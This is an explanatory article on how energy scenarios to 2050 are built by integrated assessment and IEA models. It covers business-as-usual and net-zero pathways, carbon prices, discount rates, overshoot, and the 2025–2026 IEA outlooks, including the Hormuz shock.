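# Energy scenarios to 2050: how integrated assessment pathways are built, what carbon prices and learning rates do in them, and how well they have matched events

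## What is a scenario to 2050, and what kind of model produces it?

An energy scenario is an internally consistent account of how the world might produce and use energy over the coming decades. Researchers produce it with a computer model from stated assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Many of the best-known scenarios run to 2050, the year by which many governments aim to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, and some run to 2100. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries, publishes a new set every year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, draws on hundreds of scenarios. Central banks and financial supervisors have their own set, which banks use to test how their loans would fare under strict climate policy or severe warming.

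### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes how energy use and emissions would develop if populations, incomes, technology costs and policies developed in a particular way. A forecast states what its author expects to happen. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines scenarios as "plausible alternative descriptions of how the future may develop", where "plausible" means only that the likelihood is not negligible. It attaches no probabilities to them, because probabilistic emissions projections depend on subjective judgments that researchers do not widely share. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) similarly cautions that none of the scenarios in the agency's yearly World Energy Outlook is a forecast.

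The distinction between scenarios and forecasts is less clear than these disclaimers suggest. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS, 2025), the group behind the central banks' scenarios, also denies that they are forecasts, yet it calls the outputs of one of its models "conditional forecasts" in its technical documentation. That phrase is fair. A model might compute that emissions will fall by a tenth if a country keeps its current policies. If the country then changes its policies, the scenario no longer applies and we learn little about the model. But if the policies stay the same, the other assumptions hold and emissions rise, the model was wrong.

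The IEA gives all its scenarios the same starting point, population and economic growth, so they differ mainly because of policy and how it interacts with technology and markets. Its latest scenarios also all assume that, after the Middle East conflict of 2026, ships will again pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz by the end of 2027. Comparing the scenarios cannot reveal an error in an assumption they share, which is one reason the IEA added a separate case with no energy shipments through the strait.

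An exploratory scenario starts from present conditions and policies and works out where they lead. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario (CPS) and Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) are both exploratory, but STEPS uses a broader definition of policy than CPS. A normative scenario fixes an end point and works out a way to reach it. The best-known example is the IEA's Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE), but the end point can also be unrelated to climate, as in the IEA scenario that fixes universal access to electricity by 2035 and to clean cooking by 2040. "Normative" here describes the direction of the calculation. NZE lays out what would have to happen for emissions to reach net zero, but finding a route in a model is not evidence that the world will take it.

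### Three families of model

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) combine the economy, energy, land and climate in one framework. The name covers two quite different tools, and Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues (2021) distinguish strictly between them in *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation*.

Cost-benefit IAMs are compact, sometimes small enough for a spreadsheet. The best known, the economist William Nordhaus's DICE, compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming and solves for the path of cuts that leaves people best off. Models of this type also yield the social cost of carbon, the discounted value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used this figure when appraising regulations. Disputes about these models centre on a few inputs and relationships, above all the discount rate and the "damage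 function" that converts degrees of warming into lost output. DICE does not represent wind farms or steel mills separately, so it is of little help in deciding what to build.

Process-based IAMs represent fuels, power plants, steel mills, vehicles and farmland in some detail. The user supplies a climate goal and the model calculates an economical way to meet it. Three of these models produce the NGFS scenarios: REMIND-MAgPIE, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research; MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria; and GCAM, which a University of Maryland team runs for the NGFS. The double names stand for an energy model coupled to a land-use model. REMIND passes MAgPIE a demand for bioenergy and a price on greenhouse gases, MAgPIE passes back a bioenergy price and the emissions from land, and the exchange repeats until the results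 stop changing. Most applications of process-based IAMs leave out climate damage, but the NGFS also publishes REMIND runs that include it.

A small number of these models produce a very large number of scenarios. Wilson and colleagues count 411 scenarios from just 10 global models behind the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. Agreement among a hundred scenarios may therefore reflect agreement among only a few modelling teams.

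The third family consists of energy-system simulations, which are designed to imitate how energy markets and equipment stocks develop. The most widely read scenarios of this kind come from the IEA's Global Energy and Climate Model (GEC Model). The IEA's *About the Global Energy and Climate Model* describes it as a simulation "with elements of optimisation", covering 29 regions and more than 800 technologies year by year to 2050. The model takes economic growth as an input. The NGFS also counts it among the IAMs, so readers can learn little about a model from that label alone.

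### Five terms that recur

A *carbon price* is a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. It can be a tax, the price of a tradable permit, or a value that exists only inside a model. At $50 a tonne, a coal plant that emits one tonne per megawatt-hour pays $50 for each megawatt-hour it generates. The NGFS models compute the price, while the IEA sets it before running its model.

The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a model shrinks future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At 5 percent, $100 due in 25 years counts as about $30 today. A high rate makes it look cheaper to delay emission cuts.

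The *cost of capital* is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require from a project. At 8 percent, investors who put up $1,000 want $80 a year on top of getting their money back. The cost of capital differs from the discount rate a modeller applies to society as a whole, though models often use one number for both.

The *levelised cost* of a plant is its lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, both discounted. For example, a solar plant might cost $1,000 to build, produce two megawatt-hours a year for 25 years and cost nothing to run. Its electricity would then cost about $35 per megawatt-hour if the cost of capital were 5 percent, and about $55 if it were 10 percent.

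The *learning rate* is the percentage by which a technology's unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. At 20 percent, a solar panel that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

### One run, from inputs to outputs

A run of the GEC Model begins with data on existing power stations, blast furnaces, cars and floor space, and the energy each uses. The base year for the 2026 edition is 2024, with estimates for 2025 where the IEA has them. The modellers then add population, GDP, fossil fuel resources, technology costs and a list of policies. Several of these inputs change with the scenario. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model Documentation* (2025) lists fossil fuel prices, carbon prices for electricity and the capital costs of selected technologies by scenario, so a more ambitious pathway can assume different plant costs from a cautious one, as well as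 different policies.

The model first estimates demand for the things that energy provides, such as tonnes of steel, kilometres of travel or warm rooms. It does this with statistical relationships from past data that link demand to income and population. Demand for steel, for example, rises with population and income. Existing mills meet part of that demand until they retire. For the new mills that supply the rest, the model selects among coal, gas, electricity and hydrogen, which determines the industry's demand for each fuel.

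The first block of the model adds up demand across all sectors for electricity, oil products, gas and so on. A second block works out which power stations, refineries and hydrogen plants can meet that demand, and a third works out the extraction of coal, oil and gas. Scarcer supply raises prices, which feed back into the first block, where consumers respond by using less or switching fuel. The IEA repeats this loop, so it lists prices as both inputs and outputs. The final results are fuel use, emissions, investment needs and demand for critical minerals. A separate simple climate model, MAGICC, converts the emissions into a temperature.

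Work on an exploratory scenario can stop there, whatever the resulting temperature. A normative scenario needs further model runs. The REMIND team, for instance, also passes its emissions through MAGICC, then adjusts the carbon tax or emissions limit and solves the model again until the temperature meets the target.

The models differ in whether changes in the energy system affect GDP. In REMIND, energy spending competes with consumption and other investment, so a tight climate policy changes GDP. In GCAM, neither the price nor the quantity of energy affects the GDP that drives demand. The IEA assumes the same economic growth in all its scenarios, so comparing GDP in STEPS and NZE can't show whether a fast transition would slow the economy.

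### Choosing technologies

Least-cost optimisation is the simpler of the two methods. The model finds the combination of investments that meets demand at the lowest total discounted cost within the limits the modeller has set. MESSAGEix works this way. REMIND maximises welfare, broadly the value people get from consumption over time, but it also selects power plants by cost. If wind power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and gas power $60, and they are otherwise identical, a pure optimisation builds only wind.

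Real markets rarely work like that, so modellers add frictions. NGFS lists several in REMIND: a surcharge on technologies that expand very fast, wind and solar sites graded from good to poor, and storage and grid costs that rise with the share of variable power. As the best sites fill up, the next wind farm costs more, and gas may become competitive again.

The other method divides the market according to cost. Parts of the GEC Model use logit and Weibull functions, two formulas that turn cost differences into shares. In its simplest form the logit formula is:

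share of option *i* = exp(−*b* × cost of *i*) ÷ the sum of exp(−*b* × cost) over all options

The number *b* sets how strongly buyers respond to cost. With *b* at 0.1 per dollar, wind at $50 takes 73 percent of new plants and gas at $60 takes 27 percent. With *b* at 0.5, wind takes more than 99 percent, which is nearly the same result as an optimisation would give. The formula allows for differences among sites, buyers and preferences, but modellers have to estimate *b*, usually from past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to a market that is changing quickly.

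The IEA says its results are not necessarily the least-cost pathway, because a pure cost calculation can miss public acceptance, shortages of capital and limits on how fast industries can grow. It also sees a broader mix of technologies as a hedge in case one falls short. This approach is sensible, but it means expert judgment shapes much of the result, and an outsider cannot easily separate that judgment from the model's calculations.

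### Seeing the future, or not

Under *perfect foresight*, the model solves for all years together. REMIND computes its whole path to 2100 this way, so its investments in 2030 depend on fuel costs and carbon prices in 2050. Under *step-by-step solution*, the model solves one period, carries the resulting stock of plants and remaining resources forward, and then solves the next. GCAM uses this approach, which the IAMC's *Model comparison based on scope and methods*, a table from the modellers' own consortium, labels "recursive dynamic (myopic)".

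Suppose a utility in 2028 is considering a coal plant with a forty-year life, and the government will introduce a high carbon price in 2035. In a model with perfect foresight, the utility doesn't build the plant. In GCAM it may well build the plant, because it estimates future profits from present prices, and then lose money on it after 2035.

The NGFS documentation acknowledges that no investor has perfect foresight, but defends the assumption as a benchmark for the best an economy could do with full information. Wilson and colleagues likewise point out that modellers do not design these cost-minimising applications to reproduce how the energy system actually behaves. Modellers can still build surprises into such a model. In the NGFS's Delayed Transition scenario, for example, policy tightens without warning after 2030, and plants in REMIND can then close before the end of their technical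 lives.

| Model | Regions | What the calculation does | View of the future | Do energy costs change GDP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMIND-MAgPIE | 12 | Maximises welfare | Perfect foresight | Yes |
| MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 12 | Meets energy demand at lowest cost | Perfect foresight | Yes, through a linked economic model |
| GCAM | 32 | Finds prices that balance supply and demand | Step by step | Not the GDP that drives demand |
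| GEC Model | 29 | Simulates markets, with some optimisation | Yearly simulation | No, growth is an input |

### From SRES to the 2026 scenarios

The IPCC's reports have relied on successive generations of common scenarios. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) traces their history and compares four generations. The first, called SRES after the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios of 2000, was used in the IPCC reports of 2001 and 2007. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) followed in the 2013 report. The number in a name such as RCP8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. For the next report, which began to appear in 2021, researchers combined such heating levels with five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which are storylines about population, growth and international cooperation. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines fast, fossil-fuelled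 growth with the highest heating level. A new generation began to replace these combinations in 2026. Van Vuuren and colleagues published its design in April, and the emissions data followed on 1 September.

The new set has seven scenarios, named from High to Low-to-Negative, and will feed into the IPCC's seventh assessment. GCAM produced the High scenario, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM the Low and REMIND-MAgPIE the Very Low, while other models produced the remaining four. Hausfather calculates that they lead to between 1.6 °C and 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 °C to 4.7 °C for the previous set. The top of the range is lower because Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, given cheaper renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. The new set also drops scenarios with no climate policy, and its Medium scenario instead extends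 the policies of 2025. The SSPs are still used as inputs. Researchers updated their population and GDP figures in 2024, and the central banks' scenarios take these figures from SSP2, the middle-of-the-road storyline.

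## How is a business-as-usual or conservative pathway built?

A business-as-usual pathway is an exploratory scenario in which the world makes no deliberate change of course. Governments use it mostly to estimate the effect of a proposed policy, such as a ban on new petrol cars, by running a model with and without the policy and taking the difference. Deciding what counts as "no change" is difficult because governments pass energy laws every year and solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper. A model that holds laws and technology costs constant therefore describes a sharp break with recent history.

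### Four meanings of "business as usual"

In much of the older climate literature, "business as usual" meant a world with no climate policy. The modeller leaves out carbon prices and renewable subsidies and lets population, income and fuel costs drive the result. SSP5-8.5 was developed from such a baseline. These baselines help isolate a policy's effect within a model, but they are a poor guide to future emissions now that most large economies have climate policies.

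A second meaning is that laws in force on a given date stay in force and legislatures pass no new ones. The IEA's CPS works this way, as does the Current Policies scenario that the NGFS publishes for central banks. A third meaning, used in STEPS, is that governments also carry out some of the plans they have published but not yet enacted.

The fourth meaning is that recent trends continue. If electric cars have been gaining market share and governments have been tightening standards every few years, both trends continue. Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington that compares energy outlooks from many organisations, has used a similar category. Earlier editions of its yearly report sorted scenarios into "Reference" (few or no new policies), "Evolving Policies" (policy and technology develop along recent trends, or as the outlook's own experts expect) and "Ambitious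 Climate" (built around a temperature goal). They put STEPS in "Evolving Policies".

| Meaning | What happens to policy | What happens to technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-policy baseline | No climate policy | Modeller's choice | SSP5-8.5 |
| Frozen policies | Only laws in force on the cut-off date | Spreads slowly in the CPS | CPS, NGFS Current Policies |
| Stated policies | Laws in force plus concrete plans | Spreads faster than in the CPS | STEPS |
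| Recent trends | Tightens at its recent pace | Spreads at its recent pace | Some of RFF's "Evolving Policies" group |

Even continuing a trend, which seems the most neutral of these choices, involves an assumption about policy. Wind and solar grew from a negligible share of world electricity in 2000 to nearly 15 percent in 2024, and RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that they will pass half by 2050 under most scenarios. It also cautions that maintaining recent growth rates will probably take sustained policy support. Extending the recent trend therefore assumes that governments will keep providing that support.

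### Two kinds of caution

"Conservative" is just as ambiguous. A scenario can be cautious about policy, assuming that governments will take no further action, or about technology, assuming that developers will wait years for grid connections, banks will hesitate to lend and buyers will choose familiar products. A modeller can adopt either kind of caution without the other. For example, a scenario with no new policies but fast-moving technology would show how far cheap solar panels and batteries could spread without further government help.

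As the IEA defined it in 2026, the CPS freezes policy and is based on "a generally cautious perspective" on how quickly new energy technologies spread, so they tend to grow more slowly than in recent years. In *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), the agency's chief energy economist, Tim Gould, concedes that the CPS might look like business as usual but calls the term misleading. Where new technologies are already spreading because of good economics and settled rules, business as usual would mean that the change continues, and in some cases speeds up. The CPS instead assumes that weak infrastructure, the cost of fitting variable power into the grid, scarce finance and a lack of continued policy support will slow the change.

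In the 2025 edition, the CPS led to 2.9 °C of warming by 2100 and STEPS to 2.5 °C. Part of this 0.4 °C gap comes from the slower spread of technology in the CPS, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the plans that governments have announced but not enacted. We can't tell from the two temperatures alone how much of the gap is due to technology.

### The rules for CPS and STEPS

Both scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2026 use a policy cut-off of August 2026. The CPS includes policies that were firmly in place by then, such as electricity market rules, fuel taxes and subsidies, renewable auctions, building codes, appliance standards, pollution limits and carbon markets. It therefore contains a good deal of climate policy and is not a no-policy baseline.

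STEPS adds concrete proposals and official strategy documents, such as a power-sector plan with targets for the future generation mix. The modellers first judge whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow each plan to succeed. If a government plans 100 gigawatts of solar power by 2035, STEPS might include only part of it, or all of it at a later date. Two competent analysts could reach different totals from the same documents. STEPS also includes proposals to weaken a standard or withdraw a subsidy, so it is not necessarily greener than the CPS in every country. Neither scenario assumes that countries reach aspirational goals such as those of the Paris Agreement.

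*IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025), a Carbon Brief analysis, lists what the narrower rule left out of the 2025 edition. In the CPS, Japan and South Korea do not carry out their latest national electricity plans, EU countries miss their coal phase-out pledges, and Brazil, Turkey and India do not launch their planned emissions trading schemes. Some of these failures are quite likely individually, but all of them together would require a worldwide retreat from such plans and pledges. Evans and Nam therefore object to calling the result business as usual.

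Many policies also have an end date, and the two scenarios differ in what happens afterwards. The IEA gives the example of Japan's fuel-efficiency standard for cars. New cars sold there used about 5 litres per 100 kilometres in 2016, and the standard's target for 2030 is about 4 litres, which new cars meet in both scenarios. After 2030, new cars stay at about 4 litres in the CPS but keep improving in STEPS, reaching about 3 litres in 2050.

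Consumption in STEPS thus falls by about 1.6 percent a year up to 2030 and by about 1.4 percent a year afterwards, which fits the rule that a prolonged policy should keep "a similar pace of change". A new car bought in 2050 and driven 10,000 kilometres a year burns 400 litres annually in the CPS and 300 in STEPS. The difference is smaller for the average car on the road, since many cars in use in 2050 will be years old. Even in the CPS, the fleet keeps becoming more efficient for a while after 2030, as drivers scrap cars that predate the standard.

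The rule is less clear for subsidies. In the 2025 commentary, time-limited policies in the CPS continue past their end date without getting stronger, whereas the 2026 definition assumes "no further action" once they expire. Both wordings give the same result for a car standard. For a tax credit that ends in 2032, the first suggests that payments continue, while the second could mean that they stop.

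Technology assumptions also widen the gap. In the 2025 CPS, the electric car share of sales in India and the United States never rises above its current low level. Evans and Nam report that even in this scenario, the IEA's most cautious, renewables nearly triple by 2050 and become the world's largest energy source before then, while coal use falls to a fifth below its current level. The transition is slower than in the IEA's other scenarios, and more oil and gas remain in use.

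### Which inputs stay the same

CPS and STEPS use the same population and economic growth figures. The IEA takes population from the United Nations' middle projection, which rises from 8.2 billion people in 2025 to about 9.6 billion by 2050. Growth figures come from the International Monetary Fund up to 2030, then from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics and a standard growth model based on labour, capital and productivity. World output grows by an average of 2.6 percent a year to 2050, making the economy about 1.9 times its present size. Excise duties and value-added tax rates on fuels stay unchanged.

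Fuel prices differ between scenarios because lower oil use leads to lower oil prices. Subsidies for fossil fuel users remain a constant percentage of the fuel price in the CPS, while governments gradually reduce them in STEPS. If a subsidy covers 20 percent of the price of diesel, a driver in that country still gets the full 20 percent in 2050 under the CPS but has lost some or all of it under STEPS. Carbon prices differ too, because the CPS includes only schemes in force and STEPS adds scheduled ones. Recent editions also model data centres as a new source of demand, though they account for under 10 percent of the growth in world electricity use between 2024 and 2030, according to Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025).

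The NGFS's Current Policies scenario similarly assumes that existing measures stay in place and governments do not strengthen them. Central banks use it for a different purpose, as their hot-world case for examining how floods, droughts and heat might affect borrowers if climate policy stalls. The NGFS has no close counterpart to STEPS. Its next, more ambitious scenario assumes that countries deliver their national climate pledges, including those with no effective policy behind them, which the IEA would not automatically count in STEPS.

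REMIND and MESSAGEix can assume perfect foresight, so under frozen policies a company in the model decides on a coal plant as if it were certain that no government will tighten the rules during the plant's life. A real company would worry that one might, and its lenders would worry more. A current-policies run with perfect foresight may therefore show more fossil fuel capacity than real investors would build, even if legislatures passed no more climate laws.

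### What happens to policy after 2030

The Japanese car standard is a small example of a problem that affects every scenario to 2050. Most climate targets are set for a specific year, usually 2030 or 2035. Modellers then have to decide what governments will do in the remaining fifteen or twenty years, about which governments have said very little.

A modeller who freezes policy still has to decide what to freeze. If inflation runs at 2 percent a year and nobody adjusts the rate, a carbon tax of $50 in 2030 is worth about $34 in 2030 dollars by 2050. A rule that half of all electricity must be renewable requires more renewable generation as electricity use grows. The modeller can instead assume that governments keep making the same effort, but this requires some way of measuring effort.

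Sognnaes, Gambhir and colleagues (2021) tried two such measures in *A multi-model analysis of long-term emissions and warming implications of current mitigation efforts*. They ran seven integrated assessment models with the same assumptions about what governments were doing up to 2030, then extended those efforts in two ways. The first took the carbon price that would produce the emission cuts expected by 2030 in each model and raised it in line with GDP per person. A price of $30 a tonne in 2030 would reach about $45 in 2050 if GDP per person grew by 2 percent a year. The second assumed that emissions intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP, would keep falling at the same rate as in the years before 2030.

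In the second method, a difference of one percentage point in the annual decline of emissions intensity can decide whether emissions rise or fall, and a difference that small can be lost in the noise of a few years' data. If the economy grows by 2.6 percent a year and emissions intensity falls by 2 percent a year, emissions in 2050 are about 12 percent higher than in 2030. If intensity falls by 3 percent a year, they are about 9 percent lower.

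With a carbon price, the result depends more on the model, because a price of $45 reduces emissions much more in a model that has many cheap ways to cut them.

The seven models produced a wide range of emissions for 2050. Nearly all the runs still had median warming below 3 °C in 2100, but none kept it below 2 °C. Emissions depended more on which model the researchers used than on how much effort they assumed. If that holds generally, the gap between CPS and STEPS understates how uncertain a current-policies pathway is, since both come from the same model. Sognnaes and colleagues also found that using an economy-wide carbon price in place of actual policies exaggerates how much carbon capture the models project, compared with representing the policies one by one.

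### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

The CPS was a regular part of the World Energy Outlook until the IEA dropped it in 2020. The pandemic had upset energy markets, and policies were changing quickly. The agency wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" such a pathway "prevailing in today's circumstances". For the next few years, STEPS was the least ambitious of the IEA's main scenarios. By 2024, it showed coal, oil and gas use all peaking before 2030.

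The scenario returned in November 2025. In it, oil demand grows from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media, an energy news and price-reporting company.

Evans and Nam attribute the revival to heavy pressure from the Trump administration. The United States supplies about 14 percent of the IEA's budget. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the agency's modelling of a fossil fuel peak "total nonsense" and warned that the United States would either reform the IEA or withdraw its support. The outlook that followed put the CPS before STEPS in both the discussion and the data tables, although the text mentioned STEPS slightly more often.

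The IEA denies that it acted under pressure. It says it revisited the CPS because the outlook had become more uncertain, all its member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios, and the pandemic and the energy crisis were over. These are decent reasons for having the scenario, but they explain less well why it returned in 2025 rather than, say, 2023. The timing fits the critics' account but is circumstantial evidence, and the scenario can be useful whatever the motive for reviving it.

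Others welcomed it. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a US think tank, calls the 2025 outlook a "consequential recalibration". The paper's contributors include a former head of the IEA's oil industry and markets division. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, claimed on the morning of publication that the outlook vindicated it. That was a stretch, because OPEC expects oil demand of 123 million barrels a day by mid-century, and even the IEA's most cautious scenario, which assumes slow technological change and no new laws, has only a little over half the demand growth that OPEC expects.

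The think tank Ember made the opposite objection, arguing that STEPS itself should be read as "a floor [and] not a ceiling" because it leaves out exponential growth in the adoption of new technologies and some announced government commitments. Whether such growth continues is an empirical question, and RFF's caution about policy support also applies to Ember's argument.

Bringing back the CPS was reasonable, because a finance ministry or an oil company ought to know what happens if governments fail to act on their plans. The 2025 edition left out the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which every country meets its targets in full and on time, because many governments had not yet submitted new pledges. The 2026 edition left it out again to make room for work on the energy crisis. These omissions weaken the set, because readers now have a scenario in which policy and technology fall short of STEPS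 but no main scenario in which they moderately exceed STEPS without reaching NZE.

### How the 2026 outlook handled the Hormuz shock

Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the main scenarios in the IEA's November 2026 outlook had changed little since the year before, despite what the agency called the largest energy supply shock in history. The shock came when that year's Middle East conflict curbed shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which typically carries about a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said he saw no credible way for the energy world to return to what it had been. In the new outlook, renewables still become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s, and the range of warming under current or stated policies is 2.5 °C to 2.9 °C, the same as in 2025.

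The scenario rules explain much of this. By August 2026 most governments were still dealing with the emergency and had not had time to pass, or even formally propose, a long-term response. The CPS could include only early effects, such as drivers switching to electric cars, households buying rooftop solar panels and some countries easing limits on coal power. STEPS could add new plans for clean electricity in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand, support for electric transport in the European Union and for energy efficiency in Canada, China and Türkiye, and measures to increase Brazil's biofuel use. Both scenarios also assume that the strait will reopen. A small change in the results is therefore weak evidence of how large the shock's lasting effect will be.

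The IEA added two cases to fill the gap. In the Additional Response Case, it accepts weaker evidence of intent than in STEPS. It assumes that governments turn speeches and other public statements about energy security into policies and carry them out. Oil and gas decline more steeply as a result. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports the IEA's estimate for an energy-security response to the war. In a market of about 100 million barrels a day, 4 percent is roughly the combined output of two mid-sized producing countries.

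Promises made in a crisis warrant some caution. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the IEA said that the energy crisis had "turbo-charged" the move away from fossil fuels, and STEPS showed gas demand peaking by the end of the decade. Three years later, STEPS showed gas demand rising until 2035. Birol used almost the same word about electrification in 2026. He may well be right this time, since importing countries have had two such shocks in five years, but the Additional Response Case depends on governments keeping their promises once prices fall.

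The Low Hormuz Case examines whether and how the world could manage without energy shipments through the strait. The outlook's figures suggest that importers could adapt substantially if shipping remained in danger for a long time. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), which summarises the agency's press release, reports that the amount of oil needing to pass through the strait would fall from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. Even then, the Middle East would remain the world's largest oil exporter, presumably by piping much more of its oil to ports outside the strait.

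## How is an ambitious pathway built?

To build an ambitious pathway, modellers start with a target, such as a temperature in 2100 or net-zero emissions in 2050, and work backwards to an energy system that meets it. They assume governments will do whatever the target requires.

### From a temperature to a limit on emissions

The modeller first chooses a temperature and a probability of staying below it. The probability matters because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The IEA designs the NZE to give the world a 50 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C in 2100 if it follows the pathway exactly. The NGFS's Below 2 °C scenario uses 67 percent.

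The next step is to convert the temperature limit into a carbon budget. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, by about 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes in the IPCC's best estimate. In 2021 the IPCC put the budget from the start of 2020 at 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, and at 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, the world will have used more than half of the larger budget by the end of 2026.

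Many modellers set a net-zero date instead, which is easier for a government to write into law. But a date alone doesn't determine the warming, because pathways that reach net zero in the same year can emit different totals. If energy emissions fall in a straight line from 38 billion tonnes in 2026 to zero in 2050, they total about 460 billion tonnes and add 0.2 °C. If they stay flat until 2040 and then drop to zero over ten years, they total about 720 billion tonnes and add 0.3 °C.

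The modeller then imposes the limit as an emissions cap or a carbon price, and the model calculates the energy mix. If the cap is too tight for the model's other restrictions, such as how fast an industry can add capacity, the model finds no solution, and the modeller has to loosen the cap or the restrictions.

### A budget for the century or a limit on the peak

A carbon budget can cover the whole century or only the years until emissions reach net zero, and this choice has a large effect on the result.

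A pathway can meet a budget of 400 billion tonnes for the whole century by emitting 400 billion tonnes by 2050 and nothing afterwards. It can also meet it by emitting 700 billion tonnes by 2060 and removing 300 billion from the air by 2100. Both pathways end the century at about the same temperature, but temperature peaks about 0.14 °C higher in the second.

A cost-minimising model with perfect foresight tends towards the second way because it discounts future costs. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a $300 cost of removing a tonne in 2080 counts as only about $26 in 2030. Unless the modeller restricts removal, the model will exclude any emission cut in 2030 that costs more than $26 a tonne and use removal later instead.

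Under a limit on peak warming, total emissions have to stay within the budget until net zero. Removal can offset leftover emissions, such as those from aircraft, but it can't make up for an earlier excess. Emissions in the model therefore have to fall sooner, and near-term costs are higher.

Overshoot therefore comes partly from how modellers state the goal. It also carries risks that the temperature in 2100 does not show, since an ice sheet or a species lost at 1.7 °C of warming may not return when warming falls to 1.5 °C. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed scenarios for climate models, including some in which greenhouse gas concentrations peak and then decline this century, with extensions as far as 2500 to study which changes are reversible.

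Even the straight-line path above would emit about twice what remains of the carbon budget for 1.5 °C. Any credible pathway to 1.5 °C in 2100 therefore exceeds that temperature first, and the open questions are by how much and for how long.

### The IEA's net-zero scenario

Since 2006, the IEA has built scenarios by working backwards from climate goals, and its targets for 2050 have become much stricter. IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)* describes a 2006 set of scenarios that returned emissions to their 2005 level by 2050 and a 2008 scenario that halved them. The agency developed the NZE, which cuts them to net zero, in 2021, after the British presidency of that year's UN climate summit, COP26, asked what limiting warming to 1.5 °C would mean for the energy sector.

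The IEA specifies that the pathway ends with net-zero carbon dioxide emissions from the energy sector in 2050, "without offsets from other sectors". This means an oil company's tree planting doesn't count, and if a cement works still emits in 2050, something else within the energy system has to remove the same amount.

The pathway is marked out by dated milestones. In the 2021 edition, sales of new fossil fuel boilers end in 2025 and sales of new petrol and diesel cars end in 2035. Gas boilers are still on sale after the 2025 date. In the 2025 edition, Gas Outlook reports, renewable capacity grows fourfold by 2035 and energy efficiency improves by 4 percent a year. The 2026 edition still meets the goals that governments agreed at the COP28 summit in 2023, to triple renewable capacity and double the pace of efficiency improvements by 2030. In that edition, electricity supplies 35 percent of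 final energy by 2035. Meeting the COP28 goals is partly circular, because the IEA says its own net-zero roadmaps played a key role in formulating them.

The NZE is not a pure least-cost pathway, partly for the reasons that apply to all the IEA's scenarios and partly because of its own design. A ban on new boilers from a certain year applies even in houses where a boiler would be cheaper. The rule against offsets may also exclude some of the cheapest emissions cuts, since protecting a forest often costs less per tonne of CO2 than running aircraft on synthetic fuel. The IEA describes the NZE as one possible route to 1.5 °C and doesn't claim it is the cheapest.

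### How the peak moved while the date stayed

In the 2024 edition of the NZE, warming peaked just below 1.6 °C. Evans and Nam noted that the 2025 edition was the first to go above 1.6 °C. The IEA put that edition's peak at about 1.65 °C, around 2050. In the 2026 edition, the peak is just below 1.7 °C. All three editions reach net zero in 2050.

Delay explains only part of the rise of about 0.1 °C in peak warming. On a straight-line path to 2050, each year in which emissions stay at 38 billion tonnes adds 19 billion tonnes to the cumulative total, and two such years add less than 0.02 °C. Much of the rest probably comes from slower emissions cuts in the early years. The IEA says it redesigned the scenario in 2025 with "a slightly less rapid transition" and higher near-term emissions than in earlier editions, because emissions had kept setting records and governments faced high debt and geopolitical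 fragmentation.

Returning to 1.5 °C from 1.7 °C takes roughly twice as much carbon removal as returning from 1.6 °C, because the world has to undo 0.2 °C of warming instead of 0.1 °C. If removing a tonne of CO₂ cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it, undoing 0.2 °C requires about 440 billion tonnes of net removal. Spread over the fifty years after 2050, that is nearly 9 billion tonnes a year, almost a quarter of what the energy sector emits today. Cuts in methane would reduce the figure somewhat. The IEA acknowledges that the removal technologies are unproven at large scale.

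The IEA also no longer calls the NZE a limited-overshoot scenario. This fits the IPCC's usage, where "limited" means exceeding 1.5 °C by up to about 0.1 °C. The NGFS still describes a scenario that peaks at 1.7 °C as "low overshoot".

All the IEA's scenarios pass 1.5 °C around 2030. By 2050 warming is 2 °C in the CPS, 1.9 °C in STEPS and just below 1.7 °C in the NZE, so completely rebuilding the energy system reduces warming by only about 0.3 °C by then. Most of the benefit comes in the second half of the century, after the period that most energy scenarios cover.

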